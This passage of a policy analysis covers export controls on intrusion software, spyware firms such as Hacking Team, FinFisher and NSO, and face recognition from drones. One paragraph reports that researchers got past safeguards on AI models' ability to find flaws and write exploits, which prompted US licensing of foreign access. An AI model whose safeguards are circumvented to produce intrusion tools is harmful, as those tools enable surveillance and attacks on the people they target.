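Soon after the text appeared, Privacy International defended it against researchers' worries in *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*. The group explained that the entries cover the software that creates, delivers and instructs malicious code, but not the code on an infected device. It added that the British government was spending £860 million over five years, partly to make the country a leading exporter of security products, and was unlikely to have overlooked the effect on that industry. Just Security similarly understood the drafters to be separating exploits, the pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw, from full surveillance systems, which take far more work to build.

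Maurer's defence is more specific. He argues that the American draft went beyond the text agreed by Wassenaar's members, which concerned products that companies usually develop for sale to governments. The United States added the policy of refusing exports of zero-day capabilities, which are what independent researchers look for. By March 2016 Japan and the EU's members had put the controls into effect, but the United States was among the minority of Wassenaar members that had not. Maurer also thought the argument had drawn attention away from the original problem. During the comment period, leaked files from the Italian spyware firm Hacking Team had shown that it had customers in more than 20 countries, including Sudan.

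Maurer is right about much of the draft. BIS chose to require a licence for nearly every country, remove the mass-market exemption and presume refusal, and a more lenient draft would have spared most companies. But Wassenaar's own wording puts the police console and the penetration-testing tool under the same entry, and the control on know-how also comes from Wassenaar. Privacy International's reply doesn't cover the researcher in Boston, whose problem is the explanation, not the code. Even some groups that had campaigned for the controls asked for narrower language to protect research.

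The spread of the controls in Europe and Japan is weaker evidence than it looks, because it may show only that officials can make a broad definition tolerable by licensing generously, or that some barely applied it. Maurer himself reports that implementation varied widely.

### The 2017 repair

On 1 March 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker announced in a letter that the United States had proposed removing the control on technology for developing intrusion software. She promised further talks, at home and at Wassenaar, about the scope of the remaining entries. Democrats and Republicans in Congress supported a change. Wassenaar's consensus rule, which had made the entries hard to adopt, also meant that all 40 other members had to agree to narrower wording. The American delegation took technical experts from the security community to the negotiations, but in December 2016 it failed to get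 that agreement. Most members had already written the 2013 text into their own law.

The members agreed on changes a year later, and entries 4.A.5 and 4.D.4 now cover tools for the "command and control" of intrusion software instead of tools for operating or communicating with it. The new wording describes the police console better and no longer covers products that only exchange data with intrusion software, as a defensive product might. Another note excludes software that only provides basic updates and upgrades.

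The control on know-how survived, with exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. Vulnerability disclosure means identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about a security incident with the people responsible for dealing with it or coordinating the response. The members added that national authorities can still check that exporters comply.

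The Boston researcher can now email the router's manufacturer without a licence. The police console stays on the list. The exemptions help the penetration-testing tool less because they apply to technology and not to software. A tool that generates and delivers intrusion software still fits the entry, even when its user has the client's permission.

Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who advised the American delegation, and Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, welcomed the changes as fixes for the industry's complaints. Grooten (2017) reported the news to the security trade under the title *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*, which treated the matter as settled. Hinck was less sure, because the definition of intrusion software had not changed and might still cover legitimate products used for neither disclosure nor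 incident response. The United States had at one stage wanted to remove the concept of intrusion software from the list, but the other members kept it.

Under the 2013 rule, an exporter only had to consider what the technology did. Since the 2017 exemptions, the exporter has also had to consider who will receive it and why. The same explanation of a flaw is therefore exempt when it goes to the manufacturer for repair but may need a licence when it goes to a spyware company.

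### The American rule of 2021 and 2022

BIS adopted the entries in an interim rule of 21 October 2021 (Federal Register, 2021). The rule kept close to Wassenaar's revised wording for the listed items and added a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, or ACE. Under ACE, exporters can send the listed items to most countries without applying for a licence, except in four situations.

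- The destination is one of the few countries under the tightest American restrictions.
- The customer is a government body, or acts for one, in a country that American rules class as a concern for national security, weapons proliferation or an arms embargo. There are narrow exceptions for incident responders and police in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan.
- The customer is a private party in a country of national-security concern or under an arms embargo. Banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies can still receive tools for intrusion software, and the exception also remains open for vulnerability disclosure and incident response.
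- The exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without its owner's authorisation.

The last condition, added eight years after the 2013 definition, distinguishes a penetration tester from a spy by whether the owner has given permission. A testing firm can now sell to a French bank without the licence that the 2015 draft would have required, but it still needs one to sell to a ministry in a country of concern.

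This brings the rule close to the end-use controls that Bromley and Maletta favour for other technologies, but the list entry still matters because the seller of a listed tool, unlike a seller under Wassenaar's 2003 catch-all, has to establish who the customer is before relying on the exception, even if nothing looks suspicious. Maurer suggested a similar division in 2016, with licences required only for countries with a record of abuse, but he also wanted exporters to notify the government of sales elsewhere. ACE doesn't require this, so the government learns little about sales that need no licence.

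BIS expected the rule to add 170 licence applications a year. It based 120 of these on the number of shipments American firms made in 2020, under existing entries, to countries where the exception would not fully apply. It had no data for the new entries, so it estimated about 50 applications from the $55.7 billion of exports of telecommunications, computer and information services. It assumed that 12.1 per cent of their value was subject to licence rules, divided that by an average shipment of $40,000, and assumed that 0.03 per cent of the resulting shipments would need an application. BIS then put the annual cost of the paperwork at $2,520, allowing about half an hour for each form. One commenter called this a gross underestimate because the rule was so complicated, though nobody offered another figure. The estimate excludes the hours firms spend working out whether they need a licence.

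The interim rule drew 12 comments, compared with hundreds in 2015. BIS delayed it from January to 7 March 2022 and issued the final version, Federal Register (2022), on 26 May. One company complained that it would have to check whether a researcher who reported a flaw was working for a foreign government. BIS agreed that some firms would have to, but kept the requirement because governments of concern could otherwise get the tools through people acting for them. Other commenters thought the definitions of disclosure and incident response were too narrow, since researchers also share general information about attacks that isn't meant for a particular repair. BIS replied that much of this sharing had never needed a licence and promised guidance instead of new wording.

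The fall from nearly 300 comments to 12 suggests that the revised text and the licence exception removed most of the industry's objections, though some researchers may also have stopped paying attention after six years. The comment counts measure how much the rule troubled American exporters, not whether it kept any tool from a repressive government.

### The encryption precedent

Many opponents of the 2015 draft remembered the "crypto wars" of the 1990s, when the United States tried to limit exports of strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. Encryption was much easier to define than intrusion software. Wassenaar's members agreed in 1998 to control it by the length of the key, a number anyone can find in a product's specification. Each added binary digit doubles the number of possible keys an attacker would have to try. The members left products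 with shorter keys off the list at the request of the United States and its technology industry.

Researchers had shown by then that many of the weaker methods were insecure, so a company that wanted to protect its customers needed products above the threshold. In 2000 the European Union abolished export controls on encryption between its own members, and the Clinton administration later relaxed American controls on exports to the EU's fifteen members and some other Western countries. Ruohonen and Kimppa, drawing on earlier historians, attribute the change to the end of the Cold War, the growing demand for computers and networks, and globalisation. Being able to measure key length exactly did not help governments once ordinary businesses needed the controlled products.

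Some encryption controls remain, with broad exceptions, and they overlap with the newer entries. In 2022 BIS added an end-use condition to its encryption exception because an intrusion tool could otherwise have qualified for more lenient treatment as an encryption product. A program that does several things may fit several entries at once, so officials have to keep the conditions of those entries consistent.

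In *An Umbrella in a Hurricane*, Pyetranker (2015) concluded from history that software and other "cyber products" are generally unsuited to export control. He also argued that Wassenaar lacked binding enforcement and had no rule against one member undercutting another, and he expected the 2013 amendment to become irrelevant. More than a decade later, the entries are still on the list and the United States has adopted them after first refusing, but this does not show how much they affect sales.

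Almost all human rights groups wanted encryption to circulate freely because dissidents needed it, but they were divided on intrusion software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation sided with the industry, while other groups asked for controls to protect dissidents. Without their support, the 2013 entries would probably never have reached Wassenaar's agenda.

### From intrusion software to target recognition

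Defining a program by what it does is useful only if people with different purposes use it to do different things. Intruders and security testers do the same thing to a computer, so Wassenaar's members had to list exclusions, then narrow the rule's verbs, then add exemptions that depend on the recipient and the purpose. Maurer had pointed out in 2016 that broad language lasts as technology changes but requires exporters to trust officials not to apply it strictly, while narrow language needs frequent revision.

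The network-surveillance entry, adopted on the same day in 2013, drew far fewer comments. It covers only systems that do several things together on a national-scale network, including extracting the content of communications, indexing it, searching it for identified people and mapping their relationships. Hardly any civilian product does all of that, and a note excludes equipment designed for marketing or for managing network quality. Requiring many conditions together can therefore keep a functional definition from covering ordinary trade, but a product that lacks one of them falls outside the control. Bromley and Brockmann (2026), in *Applying Export Controls to Transfers of Commercial Cyber Intrusion Capabilities*, cite reports of companies transferring tools for extracting data from phones and computers that fell short of the listed technical standards and so needed no licence.

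Recognition software is in some ways harder to define in a rule than intrusion software. Intrusion software has at least one unusual property, which is that its makers design it to evade or defeat a device's protections. A program that finds a tank in a picture has no comparable feature, and differs from one that counts cattle only in the kind of object it looks for.

A rule might use that difference and list software made to recognise armoured vehicles or artillery. Like the entry for the police console, it would identify a product by what its maker built it for. Training data could help to show that purpose, as Brockmann argues. But the rule would also affect people in the penetration tester's position, such as an investigator who searches war footage for evidence of crimes or a research group that maps military movements from satellite images. They would need exemptions based on the user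 and the use, like those of 2017. What a program looks for can also change after export, whereas a console built to run spyware is unlikely to become something else.

Following the example of the console, a rule could leave recognition software alone and control the system around it. For a drone, this would be the program that turns a recognised object into an attack. Wassenaar's munitions list already covers targeting equipment specially designed for military use, so a finished targeting system that an army buys from an arms company is probably controlled. Software from civilian sources is harder to control. An entry for programs that steer a drone onto a chosen object would also cover the tracking software in filming drones. An entry for programs that also release a weapon would be clear enough, but a maker of attack drones may be able to write the small weapon-release part itself.

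The public-domain exemption weakens any such rule further. Spyware companies keep their consoles secret and sell them with support, so a licence requirement at least covers a product that buyers cannot download. But universities and companies publish capable recognition software for anyone to use. Unless governments withdrew the exemption for recognition software, as they have for certain gun files, a new entry would apply mainly to firms that charge for their programs.

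General-purpose AI models now also raise this question. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to public reports, researchers had found a way past the safeguards on the models' ability to discover unknown flaws and write working exploits. That ability looks close to generating intrusion software. Yet the department relied on its powers over emerging technologies and over sales that might reach foreign military intelligence, not on the intrusion-software entries, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm suggests that BIS could later publish technical parameters for the models that concern it.

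The department did not have to explain why it left the entries aside, but one likely reason is their wording. The entries cover software "specially designed" for intrusion, and a company that builds a model to write all kinds of code, answer questions and summarise documents has not specially designed it to break into computers. A general image model that can recognise tanks along with almost anything else would be just as hard to bring under an entry for target-recognition software.

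## Can listed tools be kept from the wrong buyers? Surveillance technology

The scope of the 2013 entries was unclear in places, but they plainly covered the consoles that police forces and intelligence agencies use to run spyware. EU companies knew they needed a licence to sell these consoles to customers outside the EU. The consoles' export history shows how well a control works when nobody disputes that it applies.

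Spyware ought to be easier to license than most software, because the buyers are governments, a contract can be worth millions of euros, and the seller often trains the customer's staff and supports the system. The industry is also small. Bromley and Maletta (2025), in *Export Controls and Spyware*, counted 188 companies in 31 states that make spyware or other surveillance tools, such as equipment for intercepting telephone traffic. Among the best-known spyware firms, Hacking Team dealt with Italy's government, FinFisher with Germany's and NSO Group with Israel's.

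### Hacking Team

Hacking Team, a Milan company, sold software that could read all the data on a device and take control of its webcam and microphone. Privacity International wrote to the Italian government in March 2014 with evidence that agencies in Sudan, Saudi Arabia and Egypt were using the software, according to its *Hacking Team's Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities*. The evidence came from Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. The EU had not yet put Wassenaar's new entries into force, so the government used a catch-all control to make the company apply for a licence for every export. Hacking Team warned its contacts among senior officials that the requirement could destroy the business.

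The new entries took effect across the EU in January 2015, and Italy then gave the company more freedom. On 3 April the ministry granted it a global licence, which lets an exporter sell to many destinations without asking each time. Help Net Security's *Hacking Team's global export license revoked* lists the 46 countries the licence covered, including Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Egypt, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. The company still had to report where its exports went.

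After the leak of Hacking Team's files that summer, Privacy International asked the ministry whether officials were examining each sale and got no answer. The licence stayed in force until the spring of 2016, when the ministry revoked it without explanation. Some observers linked the decision to the torture and murder in Cairo of Giulio Regeni, an Italian graduate student, which had drawn attention to the conduct of Egypt's security agencies.

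The revocation returned the company to case-by-case applications rather than banning sales. *Italy's Hacking Team has license to sell abroad curbed* (2016) reported that, according to its spokesman, the company expected to get approvals outside the EU. Sales within the EU needed no licence. Italy therefore had the legal power throughout to stop a sale to Egypt, under both the catch-all and the list, but its officials gave up using it when the company complained. UN investigators monitoring the arms embargo on Darfur had more effect in Sudan, where Hacking Team cancelled its contract after they started asking questions.

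Hacking Team became part of a new company, Memento Labs, in 2019, according to the Italian investigative outlet IrpiMedia. Memento still makes spyware. In October 2025 the security company Kaspersky traced Dante, a program it had found in attacks on targets in Russia and Belarus, to Memento. Memento's chief executive confirmed to reporters that Dante was the company's product.

### FinFisher

Munich prosecutors accuse FinFisher's managers of selling without a licence (WorldECR, 2023). They describe a €5.04 million contract, signed at the end of January 2015, to supply Turkey with monitoring software, hardware, technical support and training. The EU allows most dual-use exports to a small group of close partners, such as Canada and Japan, under a general licence. According to the prosecutors, the managers wanted to keep serving countries outside this group, so they put the paperwork through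 a company in Bulgaria to give the impression that the Munich office no longer handled these customers. The prosecutors say the Munich office still controlled and coordinated all the business.

The software was allegedly used against Turkish activists and dissidents in 2017. A group of German organisations filed a criminal complaint in 2019, and prosecutors later charged four people with breaking the trade and payments act, the broadcaster DW reported. By then the companies had closed. FinFisher filed for bankruptcy in February 2022 and laid off its employees. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, one of the complainants, counts the closure as a success of the complaint in *After criminal complaint by civil society organizations*.

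The licence requirement did not stop the delivery to Turkey, if the prosecutors are right, but it gave them an offence to charge. They have to prove that the managers exported a listed product without permission, but not what Turkish agencies did with it or that anyone in Munich intended harm. Their case would have been much harder if the product had been unlisted. But the charges came about eight years after the contract, and the investigation began with evidence from civil society groups that studied the software, not from customs or licensing officials.

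Shutting down a supplier also does little to reduce demand. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, found that governments that had bought from FinFisher and Hacking Team moved to newer sellers, including NSO Group, Cytrox and Candiru. Carnegie attributes this to the money available to any firm that fills the gap.

### NSO Group

Israel is not a member of Wassenaar, but its law follows the group's lists. NSO needs approval from the Israeli Defence Ministry to export its Pegasus spyware, but the ministry regarded those exports as useful. After the United States blacklisted NSO, Israel campaigned to reverse the decision, arguing that Pegasus was vital to national security and promising closer supervision of the agencies that used it, according to Responsible Statecraft (2021).

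American officials could not refuse an Israeli export licence, so they restricted what NSO could buy. In November 2021 they put NSO and another Israeli company, Candiru, on the Entity List, citing evidence that foreign governments had used the firms' spyware against officials, journalists, activists and embassy workers. Suppliers then needed a licence to send either firm anything covered by American export rules, with no exceptions and a presumption of refusal, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021). NSO could still sell Pegasus to any buyer that Israel approved.

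The listing seems to have hurt NSO. The Office of Rep. Summer Lee's *Rep. Summer Lee Demands Answers from Dept. of Commerce* (2026) describes a severe financial decline after it. Tech Policy Press puts NSO's lobbying fees between 2020 and 2024 at $7.6 million or more, a large sum to spend if the listing had no effect. But the listing was not the only blow, since journalists had published a large investigation of Pegasus a few months earlier and WhatsApp was already suing the company.

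Pegasus remained in use despite the American supply ban. Citizen Lab concluded that it was used to hack the phone of Stelios Kouloglou, a Greek member of the European Parliament, at least three times between October 2022 and March 2023. Kouloglou sat on the committee investigating abusive surveillance (Satter, 2026, *Researchers say EU lawmaker who investigated surveillance was hacked by Israeli spyware*). The agency responsible may have bought the system before 2021, and a supply ban does not disable systems already installed.

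An American firm has since bought NSO. Its new head, David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel, promised on taking the job to get the company off the blacklist, according to *Ex-US ambassador targets Biden blacklist in first day as NSO president* (Kahana, 2025). In May 2026 Lee, a Democratic member of Congress, still described NSO as blacklisted but wrote that the administration seemed broadly receptive to commercial spyware. US immigration officers were already using spyware from a rival firm, Paragon.

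Courts have restricted NSO in ways that no licensing authority did. In October 2025 a judge barred it from targeting WhatsApp's users but cut the damages it owed from $167 million to $4 million (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). Victims have found it harder to sue. A Californian court dismissed a case over at least 226 attacks because the plaintiffs had not shown that the case belonged in that court (Smalley, 2026, *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus*).

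### Licences and refusals in the EU

FinFisher's alleged sales never reached a licensing officer, but the EU now publishes some figures on sales that do. In 2024 its member states received 320 applications to export surveillance items, approved 293 and refused 13, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). In 2023 they approved 330 and refused 20, so refusals fell from about 5.7 per cent of decisions to about 4.2 per cent.

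For other dual-use goods, governments reported 487 refusals and 18,549 individual licences in 2024, a ratio of about 2.6 per cent. The comparison is rough because the refusals may include some for other types of licence, but it suggests that officials are slightly more suspicious of surveillance tools than of machine tools or lasers.

Most of the 2024 applications were for telecommunications interception systems (233) or software for monitoring communications (46). Only 18 across the EU were for intrusion software, according to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. That is few enough for officials to examine every buyer closely. Listing hobby autopilots would produce far more applications, for much cheaper goods and from buyers officials know nothing about.

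A low refusal rate can mean that officials approve nearly everything, or that companies don't apply when they expect a refusal. Criticism from Human Rights Watch fits the first explanation. *Europe exports spyware to human rights abusers, watchdog says* (The Star, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the group accused European governments of licensing surveillance technology for countries with long records of abuse and of enforcing the rules inconsistently. Licence counts can't show which explanation is right, because one approval may cover spare parts for a Norwegian telephone company and another a complete interception system for an interior ministry.

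Enforcement figures cover all dual-use goods together. Reported infringements rose from 192 in 2023 to 270 in 2024, and penalties rose from 122 to 144, while staff numbers hardly changed. Companies may have broken the rules more often, or officials may have detected a larger share of violations.

### Why licensed tools still reach the wrong buyers

Wassenaar leaves licensing decisions to each government, and even in the EU, which has a binding regulation and a common list, members license differently. Bromley and Maletta (2018), in *The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts*, found that member states disagreed about whether particular software was subject to control, which transfers counted, and when to use broad licences instead of individual ones. Hacking Team, which stayed in Milan throughout, came under three different regimes in about two years.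 EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, has concluded that no safeguard can make spyware compatible with fundamental rights. EDRi (2025) calls for an EU-wide ban on making, selling, exporting or using it. A ban would remove national discretion over exports, but EU governments buy spyware themselves and would have to give it up.

Software can also cross borders without passing through customs. Bromley and Maletta distinguish a computer with controlled software on it, which an officer can find, from an email with the software attached and from an engineer who travels abroad to train a customer. Emails and training leave no clear physical trace, so officials find such transfers harder to stop and harder to prove afterwards, and they rely on companies to police themselves. Investigators can recover electronic evidence with digital forensics, but smaller states may not have the specialists.

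The same study found, however, that in past cases of weapons proliferation, transfers of software and technical data often had limited effect unless expertise came with them, and that both often needed controlled physical goods as well. FinFisher's Turkish contract fits this pattern because it bundled the program with hardware, support and training, all of which leave travel records, invoices and witnesses. A person who downloads open-source autopilot software needs none of these from its supplier, because volunteers publish the manuals and answer questions online.

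Sellers can also offer "software as a service", keeping the program on a server and letting the customer log in to use it. Kolja Brockmann and Lauriane Héau, in a SIPRI commentary of February 2025, identify several moments that might count as an export: when the seller uploads the software, when the seller gives the customer access, when the cloud company gets access for maintenance, and when the customer downloads the data the software has gathered. Governments disagree about which of these need a licence.

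Suppose a vendor puts a spyware console on a server in Singapore and a French police force logs in to it. German guidance requires a licence for uploading controlled software to a server outside the EU, wherever the user is. The Dutch authorities look at the user's location instead, so a Dutch vendor might not need a licence in this case. The United States does not treat access in itself as an export if strong encryption keeps the cloud company from reading the software, with exceptions for buyers on the Entity List and servers in countries under an arms embargo. Brockmann and Héau warn that such encryption rules can draw attention away from who the user is and what the user is doing.

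Some spyware firms apparently stay involved in running the systems they have sold, though nobody knows how many. Starks (2026), in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*, reported Tusk's claim on 2 December that NSO had full access to what Poland's previous government collected with Pegasus. NSO has long denied having such access. Amnesty International says NSO's internal documents show that the company runs the infrastructure that delivers the spyware and relays its data. Amnesty earlier found evidence that another vendor, Intellexa, could get into its customers' systems remotely. A licence that covers only the sale of a console would not cover this continuing service. Because customers depend on the service, a government could end an abusive customer's access by ordering the vendor to stop, which it could not do with a drone part that works without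 its maker.

Companies can also choose which government regulates them. Carnegie lists NSO subsidiaries in Bulgaria and Cyprus, and Intellexa offices in Cyprus, Greece and Malta, and argues that firms look for EU states where enforcement is weak. Blacklists have a similar problem because they name particular companies, and a listed firm can work through an affiliate that isn't named. In September 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule extending its listings to affiliates of listed firms. It suspended the rule that November and has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026).

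Finally, some sellers are based in countries that have not promised to restrict them. In Bromley and Maletta's 2025 count, 51 per cent of surveillance companies were in Europe, 22 per cent in the Americas, and 13 per cent each in the Middle East and in Asia and Oceania. Forty-three states have committed to using export controls against the misuse of these tools, and 68 per cent of the companies are in those states. About 60 companies are elsewhere, so a government that a European supplier has turned away still has plenty of other sellers to approach.

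### The EU's control on unlisted surveillance tools

The list entries cover only surveillance tools that match their technical descriptions. In 2021 the EU tried to cover the others with an end-use control in Article 5 of its revised dual-use regulation. An exporter needs a licence for an unlisted "cyber-surveillance item" if the authorities say it is or may be intended for internal repression, or for serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. An exporter who learns of such an intended use must tell the authorities, as under Wassenaar's 2003 catch-all, but the EU control is not limited to embargoed countries or military uses.

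A cyber-surveillance item must be specially designed to let someone watch people covertly by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. Under guidelines the Commission published in October 2024, surveillance is covert when the people under it cannot readily perceive it, and so have no chance to avoid it or change their behaviour. Software that copies messages from a phone easily meets this test. A shop's visible security camera usually does not, though the guidelines allow that open monitoring can become covert if someone uses the data for purposes people were not told about. The guidelines also set out a sequence of checks for exporters on the product, its possible misuse and the parties to the sale. An expert group of member states and the Commission decides on doubtful products case by case.

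This kind of test avoids the penetration tester's problem because it depends first on what the product does to the person being watched and then on what the buyer intends. It would not help with drone parts. A tracking program for camera drones is not designed to watch people secretly, so it would fall outside the definition no matter who bought it.

According to SIPRI, governments have seldom used the control so far. This may be partly because it depends on the exporter being aware of a risk or being warned by the authorities. A company that asks few questions will rarely become aware of a risk, and the authorities can only warn exporters about buyers they already suspect. Member states may also require a licence when an exporter has grounds for suspicion but no actual knowledge. Because the rule differs between member states, a notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026)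 collects these national measures.

### New entries without Russia's consent

Wassenaar's members added five categories of surveillance tool to their list between 2012 and 2019. Adding a sixth would require Russia's consent, and European officials blame Russia for the difficulty of agreeing on new entries since 2022. Members negotiate in private, so outsiders cannot check how many proposals Russia has stopped or whether other states had doubts of their own. Members still agree on routine revisions, such as the changes to the camera entries in December 2025.

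In January 2024 the European Commission proposed that the EU list items itself when delays in the international export control regimes had left them uncontrolled. The Commission first did this in the update it adopted in September 2025, which took effect that November. Besides the changes that all the regimes' members had accepted, the update added items that only the EU's members had endorsed, including quantum computers, advanced chips and some chipmaking equipment. The September 2026 update added the regimes' 2025 decisions.

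Britain has followed the same course. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) announced regulations that combine the regimes' 2025 changes with further controls on chipmaking equipment, advanced computing and specialised materials. The regulations are expected to take effect in early December. According to the notice, the further controls stem from wider international commitments on national security.

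Smaller coalitions have so far made promises about licensing surveillance tools instead of adding new ones to control lists. In 2023, 25 states endorsed a code of conduct on using export controls to prevent human rights abuses, according to SIPRI. France and Britain began the Pall Mall Process on commercial hacking tools in 2024, and its participants adopted a code of practice in April 2025. Neither code is binding. Bromley and Brockmann's guide for supporters of the Pall Mall code explains how to apply export controls to these tools, and those controls are largely the ones Wassenaar defined.

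On this evidence, the coalitions are repairing Wassenaar's handling of spyware by giving willing governments a place to share information and agree on how to judge a buyer. For advanced chips, the EU and Britain have in effect replaced Wassenaar as the source of new entries, though they still rely on it for routine changes. The replacement is quicker but covers fewer countries. A new Wassenaar entry goes to all 42 members, including Turkey and India, whereas a European one leaves Turkish and Indian companies free to make the sale.

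Coalitions also depend on their leading members. Bromley and Maletta credit the United States with showing how export controls and sanctions could be used against spyware firms, and suggest that the EU could take over if Washington lost interest. NSO's new owners are counting on Washington losing interest. But Washington is still willing to write new controls where it sees a strategic threat. In November 2026 it extended its chip rules to overseas data centres that rent out computing power to companies from countries of concern (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026), so a government that wants a control can write one even when nothing is physically shipped.

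A coalition could add autopilots or small AI computers to its members' control lists without Russia's agreement. For those parts, China's absence from Wassenaar and from the groups taking over some of its work is a bigger obstacle than Russia's veto.

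## Would controlling face recognition help?

The United States and the EU have each considered controlling face recognition without waiting for Wassenaar's members to agree. Face recognition is more like a targeting drone's software than spyware is, because it also identifies what is in a camera's picture. Its danger is easier to describe than that of vehicle-recognition software, since it can pick a particular person out of a crowd. If any recognition software suits a control list, face recognition probably does.

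### Finding a face and naming its owner

The term "face recognition" covers several tasks. Detection finds any faces in a picture. Verification compares one face with one stored picture, as a phone does before it unlocks. Identification compares a face with many stored pictures to find out whose it is, as police do when they scan a crowd for suspects. In *The Militarization of Technology*, Bromley and Maletta note that verification usually works better because the person knows about the scan and cooperates, while identification often relies on footage taken from a distance.

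Identification also gives the software many more chances to be wrong. A typical system turns each face into a list of numbers and measures how similar two lists are. The operator decides how similar they must be to count as a match, and a stricter setting produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. A setting that works well on a phone can produce too many false matches to be useful for scanning a crowd. If a camera compares each of *n* people with *k* names at a false-match rate of *f*, the expected number of false matches is *n* × *k* × *f*. For a crowd of 1,000 and a list of 100 names, a rate of one in 1,000 gives about 100 false matches, while a rate of one in a million gives an average of one false match per ten such crowds.

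### Recognition from a moving aircraft

Software can detect a person in an image that has too little detail for face recognition. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 150 papers, describes a public collection of beach pictures in which many people are between 2 and 20 pixels in size. Software can learn to find them, even though the face of a person 20 pixels tall is only two or three pixels high.

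A more expensive camera doesn't necessarily capture enough detail to recognize a face. Gorgon Stare, a system the Pentagon flew over Iraq and Afghanistan, combined 368 cameras on a $17 million drone and could watch 100 square kilometres from an altitude of seven kilometres. Each pixel covered about 15 centimetres of ground, which was enough to follow a person or vehicle through a city, but a face would have filled roughly one pixel.

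Turbulent air also blurs the picture over long ranges, and the aircraft's own movement blurs it further. From directly above, the camera sees the top of the head. A drone that flies lower to see faces from the side loses sight of people behind walls and trees. Light varies across a large scene, and haze or rain can hide part of it. Nguyen and colleagues point out that these difficulties compound one another, since flying higher both reduces resolution and puts more air between the camera and the person.

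Recent tests show how much accuracy falls. *TransFIRA+* (Tu, Narayan and colleagues, 2026) compared a general face model, trained on pictures from the web, with one trained on long-range recordings from BRIAR, a US intelligence research programme. BRIAR's recordings include footage from drones and other aircraft. The table gives the share of true matches each model confirmed when it averaged all the frames of a person.

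| Model | Test pictures | One false match in 1,000 | One false match in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Web | 97% | 79% |
| General | Long-range video | 43% | 8% |
| Trained on long-range video | Web | 97% | 24% |
| Trained on long-range video | Long-range video | 91% | 75% |

The general model would be a poor way to find someone on a list from a distance. At the setting that keeps false matches rare in a crowd, it misses more than nine listed people in ten. The specialised model finds three in four, but at that setting it does much worse than the general one on web pictures. Tu and colleagues raised the general model's score on long-range video from 8 to 60 per cent at the strict setting, without retraining the model that does the matching. They discarded frames in which a face was probably unrecognisable and gave more weight to the best ones. The technical limits are therefore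 shrinking, in part because of fairly cheap software.

Face recognition does worse on small drones in the available tests. *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control* (2026) describes a drone meant to obey hand signals only from its enrolled operator. Its face check had an error rate of 0.32 per cent on a standard benchmark, but in flight it worked at ranges centred on about one metre. The gap is partly due to the much stricter setting the team chose for flight, so one metre is not a general limit. At two metres and beyond, the detected "faces" began to appear larger as the person moved away, which means the detector was picking up something else. The identity check correctly rejected these false faces.

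*EfficientFaceV2S*, a comparison of large and lightweight models, found that all of them were substantially less accurate on images from drones or images altered to look like them. Matching whole bodies instead of faces has the same problem. In *Rethinking Air-Ground Collaboration* (2026), software that matched people across aerial and ground-level images was right on its first guess 36 per cent of the time with the drone at 10 metres, and 15.9 per cent at 15 metres.

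### What existing rules cover

No entry on the Wassenaar lists covers face recognition by name. An exporter needs a licence for software developed specifically for a weapon or other equipment on the munitions list. The catch-all for conventional weapons may also apply to software going to a military user in a country under an arms embargo. A crowd-scanning system for a police force in a country without an embargo will usually meet neither condition.

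Bromley and Maletta think a new entry is unlikely, partly because of Russia's veto. Phones, cars, banks and office doors all use face recognition, and such wide use counts against a new entry under Wassenaar's criteria. Drafters would also need wording that separates the software in a phone from the software in a police van, and negotiating that wording can take years.

The EU's experience suggests that the civilian market would be an obstacle even without Russia. The European Commission's 2016 proposal for new controls on surveillance technology included "biometrics", the measurement of bodily features such as faces and fingerprints, in its draft definition. This would have made it possible to require export licences for face recognition. According to SIPRI, companies and member states worried about the effect on European firms, and the word does not appear in the regulation adopted in 2021.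 The regulation's control on unlisted surveillance tools could still apply to software that searches for faces in data taken covertly from telecommunications systems, but not to software connected to ordinary security cameras.

The EU now adds some items to its control list without Wassenaar's agreement. In a 2026 SIPRI paper, Kolja Brockmann names face recognition as a candidate for a new entry on either list, and suggests that the entry could include parameters to help exporters classify trained models and training data. But so far the EU has added only items that all its members wanted to control, and those same governments would have to change their minds about biometrics.

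### The American proposal of 2024

The United States has controlled some police equipment on human rights grounds since the 1970s. In 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked whether it should add face recognition to these controls, and got 22 comments. Eleven preferred controls based on users and uses to an entry on the control list. Exporters argued that such products are everywhere and have many uses, so a list entry would be too broad or soon out of date. Carmakers were developing systems that unlock the door when they recognise the driver's face, and airports were using the technology for security. Other commenters pointed to governments that used it to track people and link their movements to their fingerprint, iris and DNA records.

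BIS (2024) nevertheless proposed an entry on 29 July. Its preamble described the target as systems "specially designed for mass-surveillance and crowd scanning", but the entry itself was broader, covering "facial recognition systems" without mentioning crowds. A note excluded products for detection or authentication, and products that control a person's access to a device or building. A separate entry covered the matching software and exempted software "solely for person or object detection".

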